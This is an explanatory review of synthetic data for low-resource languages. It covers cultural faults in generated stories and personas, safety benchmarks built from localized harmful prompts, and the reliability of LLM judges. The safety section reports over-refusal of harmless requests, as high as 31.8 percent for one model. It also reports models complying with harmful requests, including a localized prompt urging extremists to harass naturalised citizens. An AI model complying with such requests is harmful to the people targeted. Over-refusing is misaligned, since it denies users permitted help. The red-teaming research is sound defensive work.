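Stories had 56 percent more faults in languages such as Hindi and Tamil than in English, and four times as many in lower-resource languages such as Odia and Sindhi. Most of the additional faults were language errors. But cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the lowest-resource group, because those stories mentioned fewer culturally specific details. Stories set in towns and villages with under 100,000 people had about one more fault than stories set in cities of over a million, with the largest increases in cultural and factual errors.

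### Knowing the custom and still getting it wrong

To test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into 1,683 direct questions, which people checked. For example, one story had put a statue of the Manipuri soldier Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground, so the question was where the statue is. The table gives the results for the stories in all languages and for the English questions.

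| Model | Faults per story | Culture-specific items per story | All English questions correct (%) | Questions from the model's own faults correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 72.2 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 79.4 | 75.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 82.2 | 86.7 |

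The last two columns are close, so whether a model made a mistake in a story is a poor predictor of whether it can answer the question. If ignorance caused the mistakes, each model should do much worse on questions drawn from its own stories. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't apply it reliably when they write.

A direct question is easier in some ways, though. It points to the detail that matters, and some questions can be guessed, since 43 percent of the English ones were multiple choice or true-or-false. Only 28 percent were in the Indian languages, which may explain part of the lower average there (59.8 percent, against 76.9 in English). Chance also matters, because a model that usually places the statue correctly will sometimes misplace it, and the question set contains only the misses.

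The result is less puzzling for clichés, because a model can contain accurate information about everyday food in Amritsar and still fill a story set there with the dishes most strongly associated with the city. Llama 3.3 had the fewest faults partly because it mentioned the fewest culture-specific things, so counting faults alone favours stories that could happen anywhere.

### What is left when the names are gone

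The Amritsar story at least has different food. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) tested whether anything beyond such details changes from country to country. They had five models write children's stories in English on 125 topics, such as corruption and recognition, for children of 193 nationalities. They trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the story, then masked the words most strongly associated with each nationality, one percent of the vocabulary at a time.

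On GPT-4o mini's stories, the classifier had a nearly perfect F1 score of 0.968 before masking. Masking the top 11 percent of the vocabulary made it no better than guessing. For the other models' stories, this took between 9 and 17 percent. Masking random words lowered the score much more slowly.

The stories for different nationalities still shared phrases. "There lived a young boy named" appeared for all 193, followed by a name such as Timmy, Liwei or Arjun. Children in 58 countries "loved to play" something, such as baseball for Americans, cricket for Indians and hockey for Canadians. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert cultural markers into a shared template instead of changing the plot or values.

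The evidence for the template is weaker than the evidence for the markers. After masking, two GPT-4o mini stories for different nationalities shared 2.1 percent of their four-word sequences, up from 1.6 percent, so most of the wording still differed. Stories for the same nationality shared 2.5 percent, so some trace of the country remained. The classifier was also trained only on unmasked stories, so it may have learned to rely on names. A classifier trained on masked stories might have found differences in plot that this one missed.

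Few of the markers were stereotypes in the usual sense. Bhatt and colleagues compared them with a list of stereotypes that people in each region had confirmed. For GPT-4o mini, the highest match rate was 1.9 percent, for Australia. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that many markers are stereotypical, but the list consists of attributes such as "lazy", which can't match a name or a sport. The matches were offensive on average in 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, so the problem there is more than thin storytelling.

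### Personas and the people they stand for

The same problem arises with personas, when a model answers as a member of a group. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) had seven models answer questions as members of eight Bangladeshi groups, defined by political party, religion or gender. Real members of each group answered the same questions, and three Bangladeshi annotators judged whether each reply fully answered its question. About 87 percent of people's replies passed, compared with 61.7 percent for GPT-5, the best model. On a seven-point credibility scale, people scored 6.21 and GPT-5 scored 5.48.

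The models' answers were also too positive. They used words such as "harmony" and "freedom" more often than people's answers did, and "corruption" and "violence" less often, although many questions were about war, coups and communal conflict. A persona that describes its country only in hopeful terms isn't insulting, but it isn't a believable party supporter either. The study is small and its pass mark measures completeness, so it shows that the personas were poor but not that all of them were caricatures.

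Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) measured flattening more directly in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They had five open models write self-descriptions in English for 15 combinations of race and gender, and counted words that were significantly more common for a group than for white or male personas. The method comes from *Marked Personas* (Cheng, 2023), where such words tended to make the groups look foreign or exotic. Texts for Black personas mentioned "resilience", and those for Middle Eastern personas mentioned "faith". Texts for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had more of these distinguishing words and varied less.

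Larger models did no better: Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worst, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did best. Gemma 3 27B was also the strongest all-round teacher in Miranda and colleagues' tests and one of the three teachers behind Tiny Aya. Miranda and colleagues measured fluency and student scores, which would not reveal that a teacher writes about every group in the same few words.

### From the teacher's text to the student

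In SFT, a student model also learns how often its teacher mentions a topic. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 answers for users in Chennai and mentions filter coffee in 300 of them, while people in Chennai would mention it in 20. Each answer could pass a fact check, but the student would learn a rate 15 times too high.

Preference pairs can teach the same habit. If the better answer in every pair mentions a local custom and the worse one doesn't, as in the pair about thanking restaurant staff in Kyoto, the student can learn that mentioning a custom is better in general. As with safety data made up only of refusals, the remedy is to add opposite examples, in which the better answer leaves out the custom because the question doesn't call for it.

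Cheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that models trained on generated text might amplify caricature. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) measures a related effect. It describes itself as the first systematic study of how bias passes from generated data into models fine-tuned on it, and it covers gender and cultural bias in classification and open-ended writing. But none of the studies of caricature in stories and personas trained a student model on the text and scored the student's writing. A direct test would train two students on the same questions, one with a teacher model's answers and one with answers by local people, and apply Cheng and colleagues' caricature score to what both write.

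### Do finer seeds help?

A more specific topic reduces caricature. Cheng and colleagues tested the topic of health at five levels of detail, and the exaggeration score fell as the topic narrowed. A prompt about overcoming a fear of driving leaves less room for a persona to talk about its heritage than a prompt about cars.

More detailed personas are riskier, because they can erase real differences between countries. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured both faults on one scale. They had four models answer survey questions as people from different countries, and calculated how far the countries' answers lay from their common average:

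$$\text{CD} = \frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{c \in C} D_{\text{JS}}(p_{c,q} \,\|\, \bar{p}_q), \qquad \text{CDP} = \frac{\text{CD}_{\text{synthetic}}}{\text{CD}_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $p_{c,q}$ is the distribution of answers to question $q$ in country $c$, $\bar{p}_q$ is the average over the countries in $C$, and $D_{\text{JS}}$ measures the difference between two distributions. A CDP above 100 percent means the model exaggerates the differences between countries, and a CDP below 100 percent means it understates them.

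CDP ranged from 184 to 501 percent when the prompt named only the country. It ranged from 44 to 99 percent for personas expanded from a one-line description, and from 14 to 59 percent when the prompt added a long list of sampled traits, beliefs and habits.

These percentages make the distortions look larger than they are, because CDP grows roughly with the square of the gap between countries. If 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another agree with a statement, and a model changes those figures to 70 and 30, the gap doubles from 20 to 40 points but CDP is about 415 percent. Naming only the country therefore stretched the differences to roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size.

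The flattening probably happened because Chae and colleagues drew traits from the same fixed list for every country, which gave simulated Kenyans and Germans the same mix of beliefs. Detail would probably help more if it came from local data. The study's measure also ignores the direction of differences between countries, so a model that swapped Kenya's answers with Germany's could still score 100 percent. Despite the flattening, the trait-rich personas matched each country's real answers best in most comparisons, so a developer who checked only that match would often have chosen the method that flattened countries most.

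Long descriptions can also cause exaggeration. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) reports that in simulated social networks, the instructions in the personas, not just their demographic labels, were the main driver of polarisation. Naming a smaller place doesn't solve the problem either, since the Indian stories set in small towns had extra faults. A more specific seed also needs to include facts.

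### Reviewers, variety and unnamed groups

Local reviewers can catch what fact checks miss, as the Indian annotators did, but their judgement depends on who they are. *AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,163 stereotypes from 107 volunteers from Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria. Developers could use these to screen generated text. However, about two thirds of the volunteers were Nigerian, and the researchers found them through social media and personal contacts, so rural people had little input.

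A model is a poor substitute for these reviewers. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) asked models whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a statement as a stereotype. With English prompts about the American context, GPT-5.2 correctly classified only 13 percent of the statements that Americans don't recognise as stereotypes. The test is hard because every statement is a stereotype somewhere, but a developer can't use a filter that flags nearly everything to find the clichés local readers would notice.

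Another remedy is to vary the personas within a group. *FSPO* (2025), a study of personalisation, has a model list several viewpoints on each question, then picks at random which one the persona prefers. Ten questions with two viewpoints each allow 1,024 different personas. The paper argues that this reduces stereotyping, but its only evidence is three sample personas, and the viewpoints still come from the model. Random choice also gives rare opinions the same weight as common ones, unless the developer has local survey figures to set the odds. Pushing traits to extremes introduces other stereotypes. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), several models produced far too many LGBTQ+ and nonbinary personas when told to maximise psychoticism, a personality trait.

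Leaving the group's name out of the prompt is better supported by evidence. Lutz and colleagues signalled the group by surname ("Ms. Garcia") instead of writing "a Hispanic woman", or gave the details as answers in an interview. Both changes reduced group-marked words in all five models. However, some of the improvement may come from models not recognizing the group. One persona whose surname was meant to suggest a Black American was described as a history enthusiast from Paris.

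Surnames also didn't bring the personas' opinions closer to those of real people. For OLMo 2 7B, the average distance from American survey answers was 0.14 with names, whatever the format, and 0.12 when an interview stated the group (random answers scored 0.25). So a surname seems safer for a persona's hobbies and household, but questions about opinions may still need the group stated. For customs, a developer could give the teacher the fact itself (that staff will return money left on the table) without the nationality, but these studies didn't test that.

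## Is safety data built around local harms better than translated safety data?

Many South Korean tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit, called *jeonse*, instead of monthly rent, and scammers steal these deposits by hiding the debts on a property. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this fraud as an example of a harm that translated English prompts miss.

A local harm, such as fraud involving jeonse (Korean lump-sum rental deposits), depends on a place's institutions, history or customs, while a global harm, such as bomb-making, is dangerous everywhere. Local safety data takes more work to produce than translated data. There is reasonable evidence that it exposes failures that translated data misses, but very little that training on it makes models safer.

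Aakanksha and colleagues used the same split in 2024 for the Aya red-teaming data, the harmful prompts that native speakers wrote for the Aya initiative. According to Choi and colleagues, the prompts were gathered directly in eight languages, and each prompt has a global or local label. Small open models now give few unsafe answers to them. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports unsafe rates between 0.7 and 2.1 percent for the released versions of Apertus 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer multilingual test, the same models had rates between 10.3 and 21.5 percent, though a different judge scored those answers.

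### How MSafeTemp localizes a request

That newer test is part of MSafeTemp, a dataset that researchers at ETH Zurich published in October 2026. They started with harmful English prompts from two existing collections. A model replaced the details that made each prompt harmful with labelled blanks, translated the resulting template, and filled the blanks in the target language. It used three kinds of details: harmful details not specific to any culture, harmful details from the local culture, and harmless details. Judge models from a different model family checked the results.

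This process expanded 2,500 prompts into about 1.8 million in 44 languages, mostly for training, and another 200 into a test set of about 216,000 prompts in 60 languages.

One of the 200 prompts asks for a message urging students to bully a classmate. In a generic German version, the message urges football fans to harass a referee. In the local version, it urges the far-right Identitarian Movement to harass "passport Germans", a derogatory term for naturalised citizens. Olmo 3 7B refused all five generic versions but complied with the local one.

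This example also shows why the comparison is hard to interpret. An extremist campaign against a minority is more serious than rowdy fans, so the local version changed the severity of the request as well as its setting. The researchers acknowledge that this is a problem because every version inherits the harm label of its English original.

The local details came from "cultural cards", which a model wrote for each language and a second model checked. People reviewed the cards only for a few languages that the researchers knew. Each card in the training collection supplied 19 to 68 details, such as groups, events and concepts, with a median of 37. A judge model accepted local details in only 28 percent of the templates, so localized prompts make up about 5 percent of that collection. This filtering avoids absurd combinations, but the localized prompts still reflect the harms that a model associates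 with a country, which may differ from those its people would name.

### Are localized requests harder to refuse?

The table gives the results on the 200-prompt test. The first three columns show the percentage of harmful requests each model answered unsafely, and the last shows the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

| Model | English originals | Translated, generic details | Localized | Harmless requests refused |
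| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the English originals, but 13.7 percent of its answers were unsafe after translation. Qwen3.5 stayed below 1 percent throughout. Llama did worst in English, although part of the difference comes from the templates, since its rate was 8.0 percent on English prompts that had gone through the same refilling process. Olmo's rate on those prompts was 0.2 percent, so its rise after translation reflects a real language gap that English-only testing would miss.

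Localized prompts had lower attack success rates than translated ones for every model except Apertus 8B. These averages cover different sets of templates because local details don't fit every request. In paired comparisons, localization usually made requests easier to refuse, lowering attack success for five of seven models on this test and for six of seven on prompts held out from the larger collection.

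The average pattern reversed in at least one language, Hausa, where localized prompts succeeded more often than translated ones against seven of eight models. Against Apertus 1.5 8B, a newer model that isn't in the table, the success rate was 11.1 percent for translated prompts and 38.6 percent for localized ones. The two sets of Hausa prompts aren't matched, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a developer with users in northern Nigeria shouldn't rely on an average over 58 languages.

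*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates language from local content more carefully, using a Korean and English benchmark on threats to national security and public safety. For 670 tasks that mention particular places or institutions, native Korean speakers prepared four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and local details (American or Korean). The fully Korean version is a transcreation, which keeps a text's purpose while rewriting it for another culture. Another 565 tasks had no local details, so they needed only an English and a Korean version.

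Each task has a checklist of harmful content that an answer might contain. The risk score for an answer is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer contains item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is a weight from 1 to 3 for how dangerous the item is. If a checklist has three items with weights 1, 2 and 3, an answer containing the first and last scores 4/6, or 0.67. A refusal scores 0. Lee and colleagues averaged the scores for each model and multiplied them by 100.

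Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points, and switching from American to Korean details lowered it by about 4. With English prompts, all 14 models scored lower when the details were Korean.

One likely reason is that the attackers had refined their prompts against American models, and their tricks stopped working when the language or setting changed. To test this, Lee and colleagues reduced the prompts to plain requests of one or two sentences. The average difference between English and Korean fell to 0.9 points. The five closed models still complied less in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but the five open models that weren't built for Korean complied more, by 6.0 points. The wording of an attack can therefore reverse which language appears safer in a test.

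The models also seemed safer in Korean partly because they over-refused, refusing harmless prompts up to about twice as often as in English. But when they did answer, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful content in Korean.

Two other Korean projects found the opposite. According to Lee and colleagues, prompts that a model had adapted to Korea in the CAGE project succeeded more often as attacks than direct translations did. Culturally grounded inputs also raised attack success in KSAFE-MM, a benchmark that includes images. Lee and colleagues, who kept each threat the same and replaced only the details, attribute the difference between their result and KSAFE-MM's partly to the benchmark's images and partly to its new questions about sensitive Korean history and society. Replacing an American military base with a Korean one tests whether a model recognises a familiar threat in a new place.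 The result doesn't predict how the model will respond to a harm that exists only in Korea.

### Failures that translated tests miss

Localized prompts can be useful without being stronger attacks if they expose different failures. In MSafeTemp, with the wording held fixed, local and generic details made the models answer unsafely about equally often, but often on different requests. Of the requests that failed with either kind of detail, only 40 to 45 percent failed with both, and about 45 percent of the rest failed only with local details. A test with only generic details would therefore miss roughly 25 of every 100 of these requests, and a test with only local details would miss a little over 30.

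Local culture may not explain all 25. Models are inconsistent, and most unsafe answers came from templates that failed with some details but not others. Testing each template with only one set of details would miss about half of the vulnerable templates. A second batch of generic details would probably expose new failures too, so a fair test would compare local details with that second batch.

Choi and colleagues built a benchmark for ten countries, including South Korea, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, starting from each country instead of from an English list. For each country, models with web search looked for harms connected to its laws, institutions and recent events, and two native speakers chose among the candidate requests. Half of the 50 kinds of harm, such as phone scams, are the same in every country, and the other half are country-specific. A model then turned the chosen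 requests into 450 attack prompts per country.

On average, ten leading models answered 57.0 percent of the Emirati prompts unsafely, 52.8 percent of the South Korean ones and 34.5 percent of the American ones. The rates varied far more between models than between countries, from 2.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8 percent for Mistral Large 3. These rates are much higher than MSafeTemp's, partly because this benchmark keeps only attacks that had already worked on another model. The gap between countries can't be attributed to local harms alone, since the language, the subject and the wording of the attack all differ by country.

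The benchmark also shows that a low attack success rate in a national model needs checking, because the model may be giving irrelevant or incoherent replies instead of refusing properly. Among 27 models built for particular countries, those with lower rates tended to give more of these replies (correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly built in, because a reply can't be both unsafe and incoherent. But of the seven models with attack success below 35 percent, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than proper refusals. Such replies also made Aya 101 look safe in Yoruba.

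The strongest case for local data comes from the benchmark's other half, which has no harmful requests. Each of its 1,000 scenarios hides a cultural mistake inside an ordinary task. Someone in Türkiye might ask for help with a long list of errands that includes throwing away old bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. A good answer helps with the task and points out the mistake. Translating a list of harmful English requests could never produce this test, because the person who wrote the list would see nothing wrong with such a request.

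When Choi and colleagues asked about the same customs in short, direct questions, the ten leading models recognised the problem 83.2 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent in the longer scenarios. Every model did worse in the scenarios than in the direct questions. Similarly, models made cultural mistakes in the Indian stories even though they could answer questions about the facts.

Refusing attacks didn't guarantee cultural awareness. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most mistakes, at 76.1 percent, but gave unsafe answers to 43.4 percent of the attack prompts. Grok 4.20 gave unsafe answers to 30.6 percent of the prompts but detected only 25.4 percent of the mistakes. The two abilities were related across all ten models, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant among the seven closed models.

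Not every mistake in the scenarios is a safety matter. Writing someone's name in red ink in South Korea may cause offence, while breaking a photography law or insulting a monarch can lead to arrest. Only a quarter of the customs covered in each country concern the law. Every scenario also contains a mistake, so the score doesn't penalise a model that warns users about local customs unnecessarily.

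### What MSafeTemp's training results show

MSafeTemp also trains models on its data. It fine-tunes Apertus 8B on refusals, answers to harmless requests and general instructions, then applies DPO to pairs of the model's own answers. The harmless requests share templates with the harmful ones, so the model can't learn to refuse a particular phrasing. Some of these harmless requests are safe to answer in full, while others need a useful answer that leaves out certain details. MSafeTemp doesn't count it as an error when a model refuses a request that needs details left out.

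| Apertus 8B | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | School mathematics (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released version | 10.3 | 10.3 | 63.3 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 50.3 |
| After SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 51.4 |

The model became safer and refused fewer harmless requests, but its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by almost 12 points. The whole loss occurred during SFT, and the researchers suggest that the quality of the general instruction data may be responsible. The model's score on a broader knowledge test didn't change. The training worked less well on Olmo 3 7B, which refused 2.7 percent of the harmless requests before training and 19.8 percent afterwards.

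The safety gains are also largest on tests made by the same process as the training data. The Apertus model's unsafe rate on the Aya red-teaming data fell from 0.7 to 0.1 percent, but it had almost no room to improve there. On an outside test of toxic text in several languages, its score worsened slightly, from 4.7 to 5.8.

These results compare a model before and after training on a mixture that is mostly translated prompts with generic details, so they don't show that local data trains a safer model than translated data. The training also improved safety nearly as much in languages outside the training data as in those it included. That is good news for languages with no data, but it suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on local details.

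Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers rated samples in 11 languages, and agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones. They called 19 percent of the harmless labels wrong and were unsure about another 12 percent, often because a fictional or softened request still seemed harmful to them. Some refusals that the researchers counted as errors may have been reasonable, and a model trained to answer such requests may learn to answer some that it should refuse.

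The experts rated the text as natural (4.43 out of 5) and culturally fitting (4.46), but Greek scored only 3.38 and 3.23. Each language had one or two raters. Ten of the 11 rated languages are European and the other is Chinese, so the ratings give no evidence about the quality of the Hausa, Yoruba or Bengali data.

### Guard models trained on local data

Guard models don't have to write answers, so it is easier to compare kinds of training data with them. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built guard models for Southeast Asia in Burmese, English, Tagalog, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. A model wrote prompts about 53 cultural topics, using instructions for each topic and a persona from the relevant country. For example, the festival of Songkran includes Buddhist bathing at the beginning in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand, so advice that suits one country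 can be inappropriate in the other.

Cultural cases are often neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. A labelling model therefore judged each example ten times on a scale of five levels, from safe (0) to harmful (1) in steps of 0.25. The harmfulness score is the average:

$$h(x) = \sum_{c} s_c \, P(c \mid x)$$

where $s_c$ is the value of level $c$ and $P(c \mid x)$ is the share of the ten judgments that chose it. If four judgments are 0.5, four are 0.75 and two are 1, the score is 0.7. Scores above 0.66 count as harmful, those below 0.33 as safe, and the rest as sensitive.

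After filtering, about 870,000 examples per language remained. Thirty-two native speakers checked a sample and found that 79.5 percent had correct labels and good writing, 12.3 percent had correct labels but weaker writing, and 8.2 percent were poor. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, where the generator sometimes mixed in Thai and English.

The table compares guard models on the harder cultural part of a Southeast Asian benchmark, which the same research group built. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well a model ranks harmful text above harmless text.

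| Guard model | English prompts | Prompts in Southeast Asian languages | Answers in Southeast Asian languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 59.7 | 61.7 | 73.2 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 58.7 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.2 | 47.6 | 71.1 |
| PolyGuard 8B (Ministral version) | 49.9 | 41.1 | 56.2 |
| LionGuard 2 | 46.7 | 41.9 | 40.3 |

PolyGuard is the closest thing to a translated baseline, because its developers trained it partly on translations of English data. SEA-Guard scored about 21 points higher than PolyGuard on prompts in Southeast Asian languages and about 10 points higher on English prompts. The gap in English suggests that knowledge of local subjects matters even when the guard model handles the language well, but the two also differ in base model and amount of data. ShieldGemma, which Google designed mainly for English, came within about two points of SEA-Guard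 on prompts, though it is more than twice the size and did much worse on answers. A larger model can apparently make up for some missing local data.

In the SEA-Guard comparison, LionGuard 2 had the lowest scores on answers and in English. Its developers describe it as localised and trained it on human chats, so training on real conversations doesn't necessarily prepare a guard model for a whole region's sensitive subjects. Its lightweight design probably accounts for part of the difference. The comparison doesn't include CultureGuard, a 2025 project that adapts safety data to several cultures to train its own guard model.

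SEA-Guard also did well on general harms, even though it was trained without general safety data. On prompts translated into Southeast Asian languages with Google Translate, the 12-billion-parameter version scored 96.9, compared with 94.4 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 80.8 for PolyGuard. A model can therefore learn a good deal about harm in general from examples about local subjects. In early experiments, adding general safety data improved the general scores but made the model worse on cultural content.

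This evidence supports testing on local prompts as well as translated ones, because each kind reveals failures that the other misses. To find out which kind makes better training data, a developer would need to train SEA-Guard's base model on 870,000 translated examples per language, labelled in the same way as SEA-Guard's own data, and compare the result with SEA-Guard on a benchmark built by someone else.

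## How can generated data be checked where the judges are weak?

Developers usually check generated data with a judge model, which works best in languages like German that need synthetic data least. In Assamese or Hausa, the generator and the judge are both weak and can make the same mistakes. For example, Qwen3 wrote Bengali instead of Assamese for Updesh, and a judge that confused the two languages would have passed the text. Developers therefore need to measure how good the judge is in each language, but the most obvious measurement is misleading.

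### Why 86 percent agreement can be poor

Suppose that native speakers and a judge model each mark the same 100 Hausa answers as acceptable or faulty. The speakers accept 90, the judge accepts 90, and they agree on 86. But a judge that accepted 90 answers at random would also agree with the speakers most of the time. Both would accept an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would reject it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone gives 82 agreements. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

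$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.22$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With these totals, the judge and the speakers both accept 83 answers and both reject 3. The low value reflects a real weakness in the judge, which found only 3 of the 10 faulty answers and rejected 7 good ones.

### What a filter leaves behind

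A better judge still leaves many faults in the data. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 examples and 300 are faulty. The judge catches 60 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones. That leaves 120 faulty examples and 630 good ones, so 16 percent of the remaining data is faulty. In general, if a share $f$ of the data is faulty, and the judge catches a share $c$ of the faulty items and rejects a share $r$ of the good ones, the faulty share afterwards is

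$$f' = \frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + (1-f)(1-r)}$$

The filter roughly halved the fault rate and removed a quarter of the data. The judge from the Hausa example catches 30 percent of faults and rejects about 8 percent of good answers, so about 25 percent of the answers it kept would be faulty.

A second judge with the same error rates as the better one would bring the share down from 16 to about 8 percent if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. If it missed the same faults, it would remove none of the remaining 120. Two judges from the same model family, or two that learned a language from the same few web pages, probably fall between these two cases.

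### The same answer in 25 languages

A judge that understands some languages poorly may accept an answer in English and reject its translation. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse for this problem. They used five datasets that contain the same items in several languages, with 25 languages in all. The tasks were reading questions, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. The judges marked only the datasets' own reference answers, so a perfect judge would accept everything. Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating each language as a rater.

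Their abstract gives an average kappa of about 0.3, but the averages in their main results are lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, but its best score was 0.54, on summaries. Agreement with the English verdicts was higher for European languages such as Spanish and German, and fell to 0.002 for one judge on mathematics in Telugu. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, despite its multilingual training. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32.

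These kappas are hard to interpret because nearly all the verdicts should be the same. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, note that Fleiss' kappa falls towards zero on such data even when raw agreement is high. Two of Fu and Liu's results have almost the same kappa but very different raw agreement. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 percent of the answers to reading questions and had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 accepted only 53.6 percent of the translations and had a kappa of 0.15, which implies that its verdicts matched about 58 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent that coin tosses would give.

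The design also can't show how well a judge would filter data, because a judge that accepted every answer in every language would get a perfect score without filtering anything out.

In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) paired each question at random with a right or a wrong answer, so a judge that guesses would score 50 percent. On a test of cause and effect in 11 languages, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters judged 58.6 percent of the answers correctly, GPT-4.1 82.8 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 85.5 percent. The small open model was not much better than guessing, even though short questions with definite answers are probably easier to judge than whether a refusal sounds natural in Igbo.

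Their consistency figures are less useful. GPT-4.1 was right 94.6 percent of the time on a test of story endings, so its verdicts in two languages should match on at least 89 percent of the items. That would give a kappa of almost 0.8, but the reported value is 0.29. This may be because they chose separately for each language whether to give the judge the right or wrong answer, so it was marking different answers.

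### Better prompts help some judges and hurt others

Changing the judge's prompt takes almost no effort. Mehrabi and colleagues tested nine ways of prompting four open judges (Aya Expanse, Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) in 27 languages, 18 of them in the study's lowest-resource group. The judges gave 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5, mostly to reference answers, on translation, summarization, question answering and mathematics.

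The choice of judge explained 8.7 percent of the variation in scores and the prompting method only 1.2 percent. The interaction between the two explained another 5.6 percent, so the effect of a prompt depended heavily on the judge. For example, writing the instructions in the language of the answer raised the average score Gemma gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32, with a drop of 2.16 points in Aya's scores for Yoruba.

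Neither change is clear evidence about the judges' abilities. With the plain prompt, Gemma's scores for reference answers to questions averaged only 2.29 out of 5, far below the other judges' scores, so the new prompt may mainly have corrected an unusually low starting point. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so the Yoruba instructions given to Aya may have been badly translated.

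Mehrabi and colleagues' more informative test compared the judges' scores with human ratings for 12,565 machine translations in 11 African languages. The rank correlation between the two (1 means the same order and 0 no relation) was between 0.22 and 0.46, depending on the judge and the prompt. Telling the judge that it was a professional translator gave correlations from 0.37 to 0.42. Having it translate the text into English before scoring gave 0.24 to 0.33, so translating first is not a safe default. The study has no other human ratings outside English, so its results for summaries, questions and mathematics in low-resource languages remain unconfirmed.

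A developer also can't assume that a prompting method that works well with one judge will work well with another. For translation, the average correlation between four judges' rankings of the prompting methods was 0.46 in high-resource languages and 0.04 in the lowest-resource group.

Reward models need the same scrutiny, because they choose the answers for preference training. The simplest test is to count how often a reward model gives the higher score to the answer that native speakers preferred. If the two agree on 60 of 100 Danish pairs, the other 40 would train the model in the wrong direction. In CROCO, any fixed penalty for Danish cancelled out between the two answers, but that doesn't help if the reward model can't tell which answer is better. MM-Eval, a 2024 benchmark that Mehrabi and colleagues cite, covers both reward models and judges in many languages.

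### How often researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 language processing papers from the ACL Anthology. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human judgments or known answers in at least one language, two tested only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did neither.

Three of the eight unchecked studies used judges in low-resource languages. One relied on GPT-4o alone to score Nepali text, and another had three commercial models score answers in Yoruba. The third covered 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili, and treated the judge's preferences as the correct labels.

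The figure of 23 also overstates how much checking took place. One team built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a judge is least likely to fail. Ten of the 33 papers used only GPT models as judges. That is risky when GPT also wrote the data, because judges tend to overrate text from the same model. In a language that few models can write, the developer may have no unrelated model to use as a judge.

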